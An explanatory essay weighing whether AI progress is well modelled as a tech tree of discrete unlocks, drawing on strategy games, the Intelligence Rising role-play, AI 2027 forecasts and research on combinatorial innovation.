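# Is AI capability progress well represented as a tree of discrete unlocks?

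## What does a tech tree say about AI progress?

A technology tree, or tech tree, maps technologies as separate steps, each available only after its prerequisites are complete. In strategy games, players advance through one from burial rites to spaceflight. People who think about the future of artificial intelligence often borrow the idea, picturing a developer who completes one step, gains new powers and can then start the next. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes a game for AI developers and policy professionals in which players spend research talent on such a tree. The picture is simple, but it rests on several easily missed assumptions about how progress happens.

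### Nodes, arrows and unlocks

Most tech trees have branches that rejoin, so they are not trees in the mathematical sense. *Quality Measures for Improving Technology Trees* (Heinimäki and Elomaa, 2015) treats them as directed graphs, in which one-way arrows connect the nodes, typically without forming loops. Each node is a technology, and in the standard case a player either has it or doesn't.

An arrow from A to B makes A a prerequisite of B. When several arrows lead into one node, a designer can require all of the prerequisites or any one of them. The strict tech tree requires all. Write $S$ for the set of technologies a player has completed and $pre(t)$ for the prerequisites of a technology $t$. Then $t$ is available exactly when $pre(t) \subseteq S$, meaning that the player has completed every prerequisite. The unlock is the moment the player completes the last one and $t$ becomes available.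 Until then, $t$ is equally unavailable whether the player has completed none of ten prerequisites or nine.

Tech trees don't allow loops because if two technologies each required the other, neither could ever be developed. But computers help engineers design better computers, and showing that without a loop requires splitting "computers" into generations, each with its own node.

Whether a technology requires all of its prerequisites or any one of them strongly affects how far players can advance along a single path. Play the Past's *Beyond Trees* compares two games from the same series. *Civilization V* requires every prerequisite, so players can't get more than two or three tiers ahead on one path. *Beyond Earth* requires only one connected technology, so players can go straight to a distant technology and ignore the rest of the tree. Heinimäki and Elomaa built a deliberately faulty "any"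 tree to show what can go wrong. In their tree, a player can reach Cruise Missile through Javelin for 7 gold nuggets, while Integrated Circuit, which is meant to belong to the same era, costs at least 62.

They also measure how much of a bottleneck a technology is by the share of the other technologies that nobody can reach without it. In their example, Axe scores 12 out of 18. Anyone who calls a future AI breakthrough "the" bottleneck is claiming that this share is high, and the claim fails if there is another route to the technologies that supposedly depend on it.

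### From a board game to a computer game

Slocombe notes in *Playing Games with Technology* that the board game *Civilization*, which Francis Tresham designed and published in 1980, is often credited with the first tech tree. Under Tresham's rules for *Civilization* (1980 and 1988), players buy cards such as Music, Astronomy and Democracy, and most cards a player already holds only lower the price of later ones. Mysticism, Music and Architecture together take 25 points off the price of Law and 65 off Philosophy. Jones (1990) describes the same discount in *Civilizing Influences*, a strategy guide to the game. Law is the only strict prerequisite, since players can't buy Democracy or Philosophy without it. Loose talk of AI "unlocks" can mean either that one advance makes another easier or that the second is impossible without the first, and these are very different claims.

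Sid Meier's 1991 computer game *Civilization* made hard prerequisites the rule. *The Game of Everything, Part 1* (Maher, 2018) describes how Meier and his co-designer Bruce Shelley drew up an "Advances Chart" from history books. For example, Chivalry required Horseback Riding and Feudalism, and Democracy required Literacy. How much they took from the board game is disputed. Meier said he had played it once. Shelley, who had worked for its American publisher, knew it better but denied taking more than some themes and the name.

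As Maher says, some of their arrows reflect real historical links and others serve gameplay. Later games in the series have stranger arrows. Slocombe points to *Civilization V*, where a society needs Refrigeration before Penicillin, Penicillin before Ecology, and Ecology before Telecommunications.

All of this is fine in a game. A tech tree lets a designer hold powerful things back until late in play (designers call this gating), keep rival factions balanced, and give the player a short-term goal at every point on the way to victory. It also reduces the history of technology, which is too complex to model in full, to a list of steps that a programmer can code. But designers would have these reasons to use a tree whether or not history looked like one, so the familiarity of tech trees isn't evidence for or against the idea that AI progress fits one.

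### Five assumptions

Slocombe lists six axioms behind the *Civilization* trees. Anyone who draws AI progress as a tech tree makes five assumptions, which follow from these axioms and the on-off nodes of the formal definition.

1. Steps are discrete. A technology is absent until it is complete, and half a technology does nothing.
2. Prerequisites fix the order. Nobody skips a step, however much money or talent they bring.
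3. Everyone knows the map in advance, and it is the same map for everyone. A *Civilization* player picks the discovery before the research begins. The tree holds no dead ends, and no technology exists outside it.
4. A completed step is usable at once and in full. When a civilization discovers something, all of its cities have it.
5. A step belongs to whoever completed it. In Tresham's game, cards never change hands, and most come in only four copies for up to seven players, so the slow can miss out altogether.

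These assumptions can fail separately. Steps might be discrete and yet leak to every competitor within weeks, or the order might be rigid even though nobody can see two steps ahead. Even games relax some of these assumptions. Heinimäki and Elomaa mention that a player who has developed a new type of unit may still have to pay for it and own the facilities to produce it, so completing a step doesn't always mean the player can use it immediately.

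Scholars of technology have criticized the assumption of a known map the most. Play the Past's *Social Construction of Technology in Games* retells Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's classic history of the bicycle. Riders of the high-wheeled penny-farthing agreed that it had problems but not on what they were. Air-filled tires were more comfortable, but they slipped in mud, needed constant care and struck some people as ugly. Many designs competed, and nobody at the time could have known which would be the next node in a tech tree. The modern bicycle won once enough groups stopped seeing its drawbacks as problems.

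### How developers build a language model

Applying a tech tree to AI requires some idea of what the steps would be. Most of today's leading systems are built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The parameters start out random. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a program runs the model on trillions of tokens of text. It repeatedly checks how much probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability.

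Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text after this stage, so lower is better. It is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the true next token. If the model always gave that token a probability of 1/2, the loss would be 0.69. If it always gave 1/10, the loss would be 2.30.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A common rule of thumb for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token, or $C \approx 6ND$ for $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens. Training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations.

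A scaling law is a fitted formula that links a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. One widely used form is

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss and $E$ is the part of it that no amount of scaling removes. Researchers estimate the constants from a series of smaller training runs and use them to predict the loss of a larger one. Each addition of parameters or text lowers the loss a little, by less each time, with no sudden jumps. However, the formula predicts only loss, not whether the model can write a working program.

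A pretrained model continues text, which makes it a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. To make a reasoning model, they add reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, often ones whose answers a program can check, and training reinforces the approaches that succeeded. The resulting model works through a problem at length before answering.

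With that much in place, one can draw a small AI tech tree.

| Step | Complete all of these first |
|---|---|
| Pretrained language model | (none) |
| Following instructions | Pretrained language model |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Pretrained language model |
| Using software tools | Following instructions |
| Agent that does a day's programming unaided | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; using software tools |

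Under the strict rules, a developer who has everything except the reasoning step cannot start on the agent. The arrows here are only illustrative and are easy to dispute. Perhaps the developer could build a clumsy agent anyway, in which case the reasoning step would help but wouldn't be required, like one of Tresham's discounts.

A more basic problem with the table is that its rows are different kinds of things. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is a method, a way of building systems. Using software tools is an ability, something a system can do. If the table had a row for "software companies fix bugs in hours instead of weeks", that would be an effect, a change in the world. A game can combine all three in a single node, so that a player who researches Chivalry gets the idea, the knights and the advantage in battle almost at once. In AI the three may well arrive at different times. A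 method could appear in a particular paper on a particular date, while the ability it supports improves gradually over several model generations and the effect comes only after customers reorganize their work. A tree might therefore represent one of the three well and the other two badly.

### Measuring what a model can do

Researchers usually track abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Each benchmark can only distinguish between models within a narrow range of ability. The first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, even though the second was much more capable. On easy benchmarks, strong models all score close to full marks.

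Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by stitching many benchmarks together. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and suppose that

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit ahead scores 73%, and two units ahead 88%. They then looked for the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared in this way even if they never sat the same test. The research group Epoch AI applies the method to continuously updated data, on a more readable scale, and publishes the result as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

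Ho and colleagues used no dates or compute figures in the fit, so they did not assume that progress over time is smooth. They did assume that one number can represent a model's ability, which they concede is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the fit predicted on a programming benchmark, and several of them did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Because the index gives each model a single number, it cannot show branches in a tech tree. If two developers had gone down different branches, their models could have similar index scores, and the difference would appear only where their results on particular benchmarks departed from the fit.

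The other common measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, so it can't yet do two hours' work reliably. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score tracks the logarithm of the time horizon closely ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each extra unit of capability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long.

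### Three other ways to draw it

A continuous trend has no nodes. The forecaster plots a quantity such as the ECI against time and extends the line. A milestone, meaning a named achievement whose arrival a forecaster tries to date, becomes a height on the chart, and the line continues unchanged after reaching it. This method gives dates, which a bare tree lacks, but it omits the reasons a tree gives for the order of events. Ho and colleagues, who extend a trend line themselves, warn that the exercise leaves out whatever drives the trend.

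A network of combinations still treats technologies as separate but doesn't place them on a fixed chart. On this view, called combinatorial innovation, new technologies are mostly new combinations of existing ones. *Beyond Trees* illustrates it with John Law's study of Portuguese ships in the age of exploration. The strategy game *Age of Empires II* shows naval technology as a ladder of improvements. Law, by contrast, described a ship that combined a magnetic compass, a mixed rig and a newly found sailing route that made the most of winds and currents, and he argued that it was no further up a ladder than Muslim ships of the time. Technologies still have prerequisites, since nobody can combine parts that don't exist, but the list of technologies is never finished, because people keep making combinations that no one had put on the chart.

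Diffusion is the spread of a technique, so it shifts attention from who invents the technique to who has it. The medieval strategy game *Crusader Kings II* works roughly this way, as *Social Construction of Technology in Games* describes. One province develops a better bow or a better way of farming, and the technique slowly spreads to its neighbors. If a rival conquers the province, the knowledge stays there. Henrik Fahraeus, the game's lead designer, explained that many medieval advances took centuries to cross the continent. A chart of diffusion would show the share of provinces, firms or people that use a technique at each date, with no single moment of arrival. An AI system that can draft a legal contract might exist in one laboratory this year, reach a tenth of law firms two years later and reach most of them long after that. A forecaster who asks when AI "got" contract drafting would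 have to say which of those dates they mean.

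## How do AI scenarios and strategy games use tech trees?

Intelligence Rising, a role-play game by Avin and colleagues, began in 2017 without a tech tree, and its designers ran it free-form for two years. Players acted as presidents, defense ministers or chief executives and tried whatever they liked, and a facilitator told them what happened next. The course of technology therefore depended heavily on what the facilitator believed about AI. In 2019 the designers spent five days in Oxford turning it into a game with fixed rules, including a tech tree (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*).

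### A tree with dice

In the 2019 version, eight players form four teams: the US government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn, the teams negotiate and then secretly commit to their moves, which the facilitator resolves all at once. A team gets two open-ended policy actions, such as a regulation, a treaty or a cyberattack, and has a limited supply of AI "talent" to allocate.

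Teams can assign talent to research or development. Research pursues a technology on a tree that the designers drew beforehand, where technologies have prerequisites. Development turns a technology into a product or capability. Each unit of talent on a project gives the team one roll of a die. Suppose, for illustration, that a single six is enough for success. One unit of talent would then succeed 17% of the time, three units 42% and six units 67%, so adding talent would improve the odds but never guarantee success. Each product has a card that lists the technology it requires and its effect on the game's running totals, including "world chaos", a measure of global instability. Teams can do their research in public or in secret.

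This tree separates methods from abilities better than the one in *Civilization* does. After developing a technology, a team must use more talent to turn it into a product it can deploy, which leaves less talent for the next technology. Dice rolls also make it uncertain when a project will finish. But the game still treats abilities and effects as one thing, because a finished product changes the totals immediately, without years of slow adoption.

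In early games, the number of options overwhelmed players as more of the tree opened up. Some chose at random, some quickly settled for a project that seemed good enough, and others picked a distant technology and worked toward it. Avin and colleagues thought the rules were partly responsible, though they suspected that real decision-makers might face the same problem. Some players also proposed products that weren't in the game, which is hard to do in *Civilization* but common in real industries.

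### From a tree to two lanes

When the designers moved the game online in 2020, they simplified the tree to two lanes of rising levels, one for language and modeling the world and one for reinforcement learning in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and final level leads to "radically transformative AI", meaning systems that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. The designers also added conditions for winning, conditions under which everybody loses, and "concerns", which are harms from particular applications that players can try to mitigate.

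A lane still has prerequisites but hardly any branches. A team can decide how much to invest in each lane, but it can't find a different route to the top. This makes the game easier to play, and because all the rivals follow the same route, it is always clear who is ahead. On a branching tree, two companies that had completed different technologies might be impossible to rank, and it would be less obvious that they were in a race.

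### What happened in 43 games

The 2024 paper draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran them. All three had helped design the game, and they also co-wrote the paper.

Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form about the main events after each game, but forms exist for 17 of the 43 games. Alexander Saeri, the one author who had not run any games, gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms. Each facilitator then separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three then worked together to sort their answers into clusters. The evidence is therefore the organized memories of three designers, as they acknowledge, and most of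 the findings are described as happening "often" or "usually" rather than counted.

According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, more than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. They call this "winners take all rather than winner takes all". Technology companies nearly always raced when research was public. Governments and companies stole each other's secrets. Governments mostly reacted to the last wave of products instead of preparing for the next. Global stability typically fell from 7 out of 10 at the start to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the side winning it.

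The rules may well have produced the ties. A turn covers two years, and the facilitator resolves all moves at once, so two teams that would have finished eighteen months apart can finish together. All the teams advance along the same lanes, and a public breakthrough lets every company attempt the next step. If no team has made a breakthrough, the facilitator can introduce it as an independent discovery. A team that is behind can also steal the research. We therefore can't infer from the game whether a real leader would be days or years ahead, which greatly affects how much the first developer gains.

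Ties also make a bad ending more likely, because each team that reaches the top rolls separately for safety and the game ends badly if any of them fails. If each team had a 30% chance of failure (again an invented number), the chance of a bad ending would be 30% with one team, 51% with two and 66% with three.

The finding about slow governments also partly reflects the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set it up so that companies would race ahead and cause problems unless governments acted early. But the government players were free to act early and mostly didn't.

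Other behavior is harder to attribute to the rules, because no rule required it. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but their players spent most of the game at the same table, planning as a single team. American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. But the players came mainly from Europe and North America, so this behavior may reflect only what people from those regions believe about China.

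Most worryingly, no team ever delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of safety concerns, even though facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game and many players already knew and cared about AI safety. Part of the reason is presumably that the victory conditions pushed teams toward deployment. Some players did agree to pause before anyone had the final technology, and those games tended to end better.

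If the designers replaced the discrete levels with a continuous score, teams would probably still race, steal and break their promises, because those behaviors come from rivalry and secrecy.

### A pace that was too fast, until it wasn't

The designers made technology advance faster in the game than their own median forecasts predicted. They wanted players to feel that progress might be quicker than expected, and a short timeline also kept the world's politics recognizable. In 2020, Avin and colleagues listed the faster pace as a limitation and warned players about it after every game. By 2024, the designers had concluded that this pace was closer to reality than their forecasts had been.

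That is a point in favor of the game, but it's weak evidence for the tree's discrete steps, because a straight line with the same slope would have been just as accurate. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that the game missed the importance of startups. Its companies are giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, whereas startups built many of the most innovative systems.

### The milestones of AI 2027

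*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known AI scenario, also draws on wargames, along with trend extrapolation and expert feedback. It tells a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

The last part of the story passes through four milestones in order. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines and dates them. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more training compute. They also guessed how much the AI at each milestone would speed up research on algorithms.

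| Milestone | Date in the scenario | Human-only years to the next milestone (median) | Research speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 4 (but a 15% chance of 0) | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 19 | 25x |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 95 | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | (none) | 2,000x |

The medians add up to 118 years of human research, which takes nine months in the scenario. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 80% confidence interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years to a million years.

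The order of these milestones follows from their definitions, though the sequence looks like a tech tree with a single branch. A superhuman coder can do the coding involved in AI research faster and more cheaply than the best human coder. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job, including choosing which experiments to run. Since coding is part of that job, the coder can't arrive after the researcher. But a company doesn't necessarily have to finish one system before starting on the other, and Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, or very nearly one.

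The milestones are also cutoffs on a continuous scale. To count as a superhuman coder, a system must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and 5% of the company's computing power must be enough to run 30 copies for every human researcher. A system 25 times as fast would miss the milestone but be almost as useful.

Between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gradually raises the AI research speedup from a factor of 5 to a factor of 25. At a constant factor of 5, four years of human work would take almost ten months, and at a constant factor of 25, about two. With the gradual increase, the simulation gives a median of about three and a half months, counting the cases with no gap at all. Unlike in a strict tech tree, partial progress matters here because it speeds up the remaining work.

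One part of the forecast does resemble a tech tree. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what might separate the coder from the researcher. They give a 25% chance that developers would need only new training environments, a 30% chance that those environments would also take much more compute, and a 30% chance that developers would face a scientific problem requiring new methods. That last case is a missing node in the tree, but nobody in 2027 would know in advance what it contained, the way a *Civilization* player does.

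Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on quantitative measures had gone at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. But a single figure for pace is only meaningful if events come in roughly the order the scenario gave. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) judged the early-2026 chapter on automated coding "very on-point", but they saw no sign that China was merging its AI projects and giving heavy priority to acquiring compute, as the mid-2026 chapter had predicted. A scenario can therefore be roughly right about when AI abilities arrive but wrong about how the world responds to them.

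### Curves under the steps

At the end of 2025, the group behind the scenario replaced its forecasting method with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a set of equations that anyone can run online with their own settings. The model has three stages: automating coding, automating research judgment, and rapid self-improvement. The same equations apply in all three, so the milestones only mark where the main drivers of progress change. For example, once AI writes all the code, faster coding helps less and less because computing power limits experiments. Skill at choosing good experiments then matters more.

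The first milestone in the new model is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimated when it would arrive using the time horizons that METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures on software tasks. They extended the trend and guessed how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need.

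This method has a serious weakness. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) complains that one setting, which controls how sharply the time-horizon curve bends upward, can move the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. The milestone is defined the same way in both cases, so the 21-year difference comes entirely from the shape of the curve.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added other ways to date the milestone. The simplest uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. If $u_0$ is today's uplift and the part above 1 doubles every $d$ months, the uplift after $t$ months is

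$$u(t) = 1 + (u_0 - 1) \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in the spring of 2028. The curve is smooth throughout, and the "step" is the date when uplift passes 20.

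In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling above 100%. If the ceiling were exactly 100%, the curve would never reach it, and humans would always be better at some important coding task. Another setting determines whether automation comes gradually or nearly all at once as ability rises. The model doesn't assume discrete unlocks, but someone who believes in them can choose settings that produce something close to one.

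Over a year and a half, the forecasters revised their dates much more than their milestones, which barely changed. They replaced the superhuman coder with the slightly less demanding Automated Coder and added an AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Their new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one, mostly because they had changed their assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research. Then, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, largely because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

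The biggest surprise came in November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup by then below 4%. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. Seven months before, Lifland's median forecast for automated coding, an easier milestone, had been mid-2030.

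The ladder did not help the forecasters avoid this error. It set out the order of the steps, which was never really in dispute, but the model was wrong about the speed.

### Why designers still use steps

Strategy games use tech trees partly because a facilitator needs rules that can be applied in minutes. In the free-form version of the game, players could explore anything, but no two games were alike, so patterns were hard to find. Avin and colleagues added structure to study particular questions, such as when a company keeps its research secret and how it balances risky basic research against profitable products.

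Steps that use up limited resources also force players to choose. When safety research and the next level compete for the same talent, how a company divides that talent shows which it values more. In Intelligence Rising, companies often put most of their talent into unlocking the next level and turned to the missing safety technologies only near the end. In a seminar on the same subject, most participants would probably agree that safety is important, but they wouldn't have to give anything up for it.

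Designers also argue that a definite picture makes assumptions visible. In the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that specific hypotheses are worth working through even when each is unlikely. While rebuilding their model, his group's forecasters found that the old one implicitly assumed software improvements weren't getting harder to find. Correcting that, along with an overestimate of how much early AI systems would help, made the median date about two years later. This is a good argument for writing assumptions down but not much of an argument for trees, because the mistakes were in the curve leading up to the first milestone.

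Some evidence supports using role play to predict what people will do. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong in which groups acting out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only imagined themselves in the other side's position. This is a reason to trust a game's predictions about how governments might behave once a technology exists, but not its predictions about which technology comes next.

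This limitation matters for teaching. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the game can greatly change players' beliefs. Players came to see transformative AI as possible, and the tree in particular helped them form a more detailed picture of AI progress. These are the facilitators' impressions, but if they are right, players are learning from a tree and a timetable that the designers chose. The designers conclude that "there is no predetermined path that AI technology is bound to follow", but players who have just progressed through four fixed levels could reasonably think there is one.

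## Does technology in general advance by unlocking new combinations?

The theory of combinatorial innovation gives some support to the idea of a tech tree. If people make new technologies mostly by combining existing ones, nearly every invention has prerequisites, and each new one makes others possible. But researchers who have developed the theory using simulations, patent records and algebra have mostly found that the order of inventions isn't fixed and that many separate inventions can add up to a smooth curve.

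### Technologies made from technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur is probably the theory's best-known advocate. One of his examples, described in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (Arthur and Polak, 2004), is radio. In 1912, engineers combined the triode vacuum tube with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made possible the oscillator, which generates a pure wave, and then the mixer, which shifts a signal to another frequency. With these and some standard parts, engineers could build radio transmitters and receivers, which made broadcasting possible.

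Arthur (2016) reduces the process to four steps: starting with a stock of elements, combining some of them (perhaps at random), keeping any useful combination, and adding it to the stock. The last step matters most because it lets inventors treat a whole combination, such as an amplifier, as a single part.

The biologist Stuart Kauffman calls everything one step beyond what already exists the "adjacent possible". It resembles the list of technologies available to research next in *Civilization*, except that a player can read the list and an inventor cannot. Arthur wrote in New Scientist (2009) that all future technologies will derive from those that exist now, "though we cannot say exactly how". The theory therefore traces every invention to earlier ones but doesn't predict what will be developed from it.

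Arthur thinks new components can also come from discoveries about nature, not just from combination. In *Does Technology Evolve?* (2009), he says that people sometimes use existing technologies to capture a newly discovered natural phenomenon, which then becomes a building block itself. X-rays, for instance, were discovered before any machine used them. On a tech tree, such a discovery would be a new root partway up. He also says that most new technologies serve their own purpose and never become components of anything else, so a realistic tree would consist largely of dead ends.

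### An experiment with logic circuits

The best evidence for stepping stones comes from Arthur and Polak's computer simulation. Its technologies are logic circuits, which take in and put out bits (zeros and ones). The program began with a single component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. Arthur and Polak also gave it a list of "needs", meaning useful functions such as AND, OR, comparing two numbers, and adding numbers of up to eight bits.

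At each step, the program combined up to 12 components at random and tested the resulting circuit. It kept any circuit that came closer to meeting a need than all earlier ones, or that did the same job more efficiently. Each circuit it kept became a single component for use in later steps.

Typical runs lasted 250,000 steps and produced circuits as complicated as a 4-bit adder. When Arthur and Polak cut the list to needs that seemed relevant to addition, the program found an 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. There are more than $10^{177{,}554}$ possible functions with the adder's 16 inputs and 9 outputs, so random wiring alone would essentially never have found the right one.

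The program succeeded because it had found simpler useful circuits first. An important one was the full adder, which adds two bits and a carried bit. When Arthur and Polak took the full adder off the list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. In *An Experiment in Evolution*, Arthur suggests that radar might likewise never have developed without radio and the need for radio communication.

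Progress also came in bursts. Almost nothing happened for long stretches, then a full adder might appear after, say, 32,000 steps, with 2-, 3- and 4-bit adders following fairly quickly. This experiment is a good starting point for defending the tech tree.

Even here, though, the full adder wasn't a strict prerequisite. Engineers can build any logic circuit from NAND gates alone, so an 8-bit adder logically requires nothing else. Stepping stones matter because they make the search short enough to succeed. They are like the discounts on later cards in Tresham's board game, but so large that nobody could afford the later cards without them.

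The program also didn't need to finish the full adder first. With the full adder on the list, it occasionally found the 2-bit adder first, because circuits partway to one were also useful for the other. Unfinished work could be useful even when the full adder came first. The program combined a finished full adder with an AND circuit to make TECH-712, which got the two high-order digits of a 2-bit sum right and the lowest digit wrong. The program kept it as the best attempt so far and later added wiring to correct the error. The faulty adder became the main component of a working one, which couldn't happen in a strict tech tree, where an unfinished technology does nothing.

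The order of discovery also varied between runs. Negation ("not A") is a simpler function than implication ("if A then B"), but in some runs the program found implication first and built many later circuits from it. The use of implication declined only as components with fewer parts became available. Arthur compares this to metals. If people discover bronze before iron, they make many of their tools from bronze, but they would have made the same tools from iron if they had discovered it first. An arrow from bronze to tools would correctly record the order of events, but it would wrongly imply that toolmaking requires bronze.

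The map also shrank at times. When the program found a better circuit, it replaced the old one everywhere, and components that only the old circuit had used dropped out too, sometimes many at once. In *Civilization*, by contrast, players keep their older technologies when they unlock better ones.

Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs themselves, and most of the harder needs repeat the simpler ones in a regular pattern. When they asked for random functions instead, the program often couldn't reach them, and random functions of middling size made worse stepping stones. The experiment is therefore evidence that stepping stones matter when complicated things have a regular structure, which may or may not be true of real technology. Engineers also don't wire parts together at random, so they can presumably skip some steps that a random search can't.

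### Two centuries of patents

*Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) used US patents from 1790 to 2010 to measure how often inventors combine technologies. Patent examiners label each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes, and some are very specific, such as the one for using superconductors above 30 kelvin in measuring and testing.

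Youn and colleagues found that 77% of patents have at least two codes. In the nineteenth century, nearly half had only one, but by the end of the period that share had fallen to about 12%. Until about 1870, the number of codes grew along with the number of patents. After that, new codes appeared much more slowly, while patents and new combinations of codes kept growing together. About 60% of new patents introduced a new combination, and the other 40% reused an existing one.

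If these figures are right, inventors have spent more than a century mostly recombining a slowly growing stock of components. This fits the theory well but the tree less well, because progress on a tree means completing new nodes, and most of the novelty here is in the connections between components.

Inventors have also tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations. Some of the rest are presumably useless, like the espresso-making toothbrushes that Youn and colleagues mention. But inventors also return to familiar combinations far more often than they would if they searched at random, and about half of recent combinations join codes from the same broad class. Even the patent for recombinant DNA, widely regarded as a breakthrough, has 20 of its 24 codes in one class.

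These results have some weaknesses. The codes cover only what is new about an invention, so they don't list all its parts, and they don't show that any part was indispensable. A patent can cover only one closely integrated invention, so inventors can patent the components of a jet engine but not the engine itself, even though "jet engine" is a typical entry on a tech tree. When examiners create a new code, they also apply it to older patents, which moves the code's first appearance back in time and may exaggerate the slowdown after 1870.

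The share may also not have held steady at 60%. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones (2022) cites work by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas in which the share of patents with a novel combination rose from 50% in the 1800s to more than 75% in recent decades. The two groups agree that combination is common. Songyuan Teng, another economist working on the question, thinks the evidence for combinatorial growth is thin overall.

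### Cocoa and cayenne

*Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation* (Fink, Reeves and colleagues, 2016) found that a component's usefulness, defined as the number of products one can make that contain it, depends heavily on what other components an inventor has. The paper studied 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. On a tech tree, by contrast, the arrows leading out of a technology show what it is good for, and they never change.

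In the full kitchen, cayenne is more useful than cocoa, appearing in 7,950 recipes against cocoa's 4,801. But in a kitchen with only a third of the ingredients, cocoa is more useful, with roughly 85 recipes to cayenne's 40. This is because cayenne recipes are more complicated, averaging 10.6 ingredients against 7.2 for cocoa recipes, so a small kitchen is more likely to lack something they need.

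Fink and colleagues prove a general rule behind this. Take a component and count the products of $s$ components that contain it. If the number of components an inventor owns grows from $n$ to $n'$, the number of these products the inventor can make grows on average by a factor of about

$$\left(\frac{n'}{n}\right)^{s-1}$$

because each of the other $s-1$ components also has to be on hand. If the stock triples, the inventor can make 3 times as many two-part products with a given component, but 81 times as many five-part products. Components that belong to complicated products therefore start out nearly worthless and become valuable late. To someone who didn't see this coming, it would look like luck.

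Software tools often change rank in usefulness in this way, though letters hardly ever do. The most useful tools for a firm that knows 40 of them are quite different from the most useful ones for a firm that knows 160. In the software data, a short-sighted strategy of always taking the tool that helps most right now leads by about a factor of ten at first, but a far-sighted strategy overtakes it and ends up well ahead. If AI methods behave like software tools, we can't judge a method's importance by what it has made possible so far.

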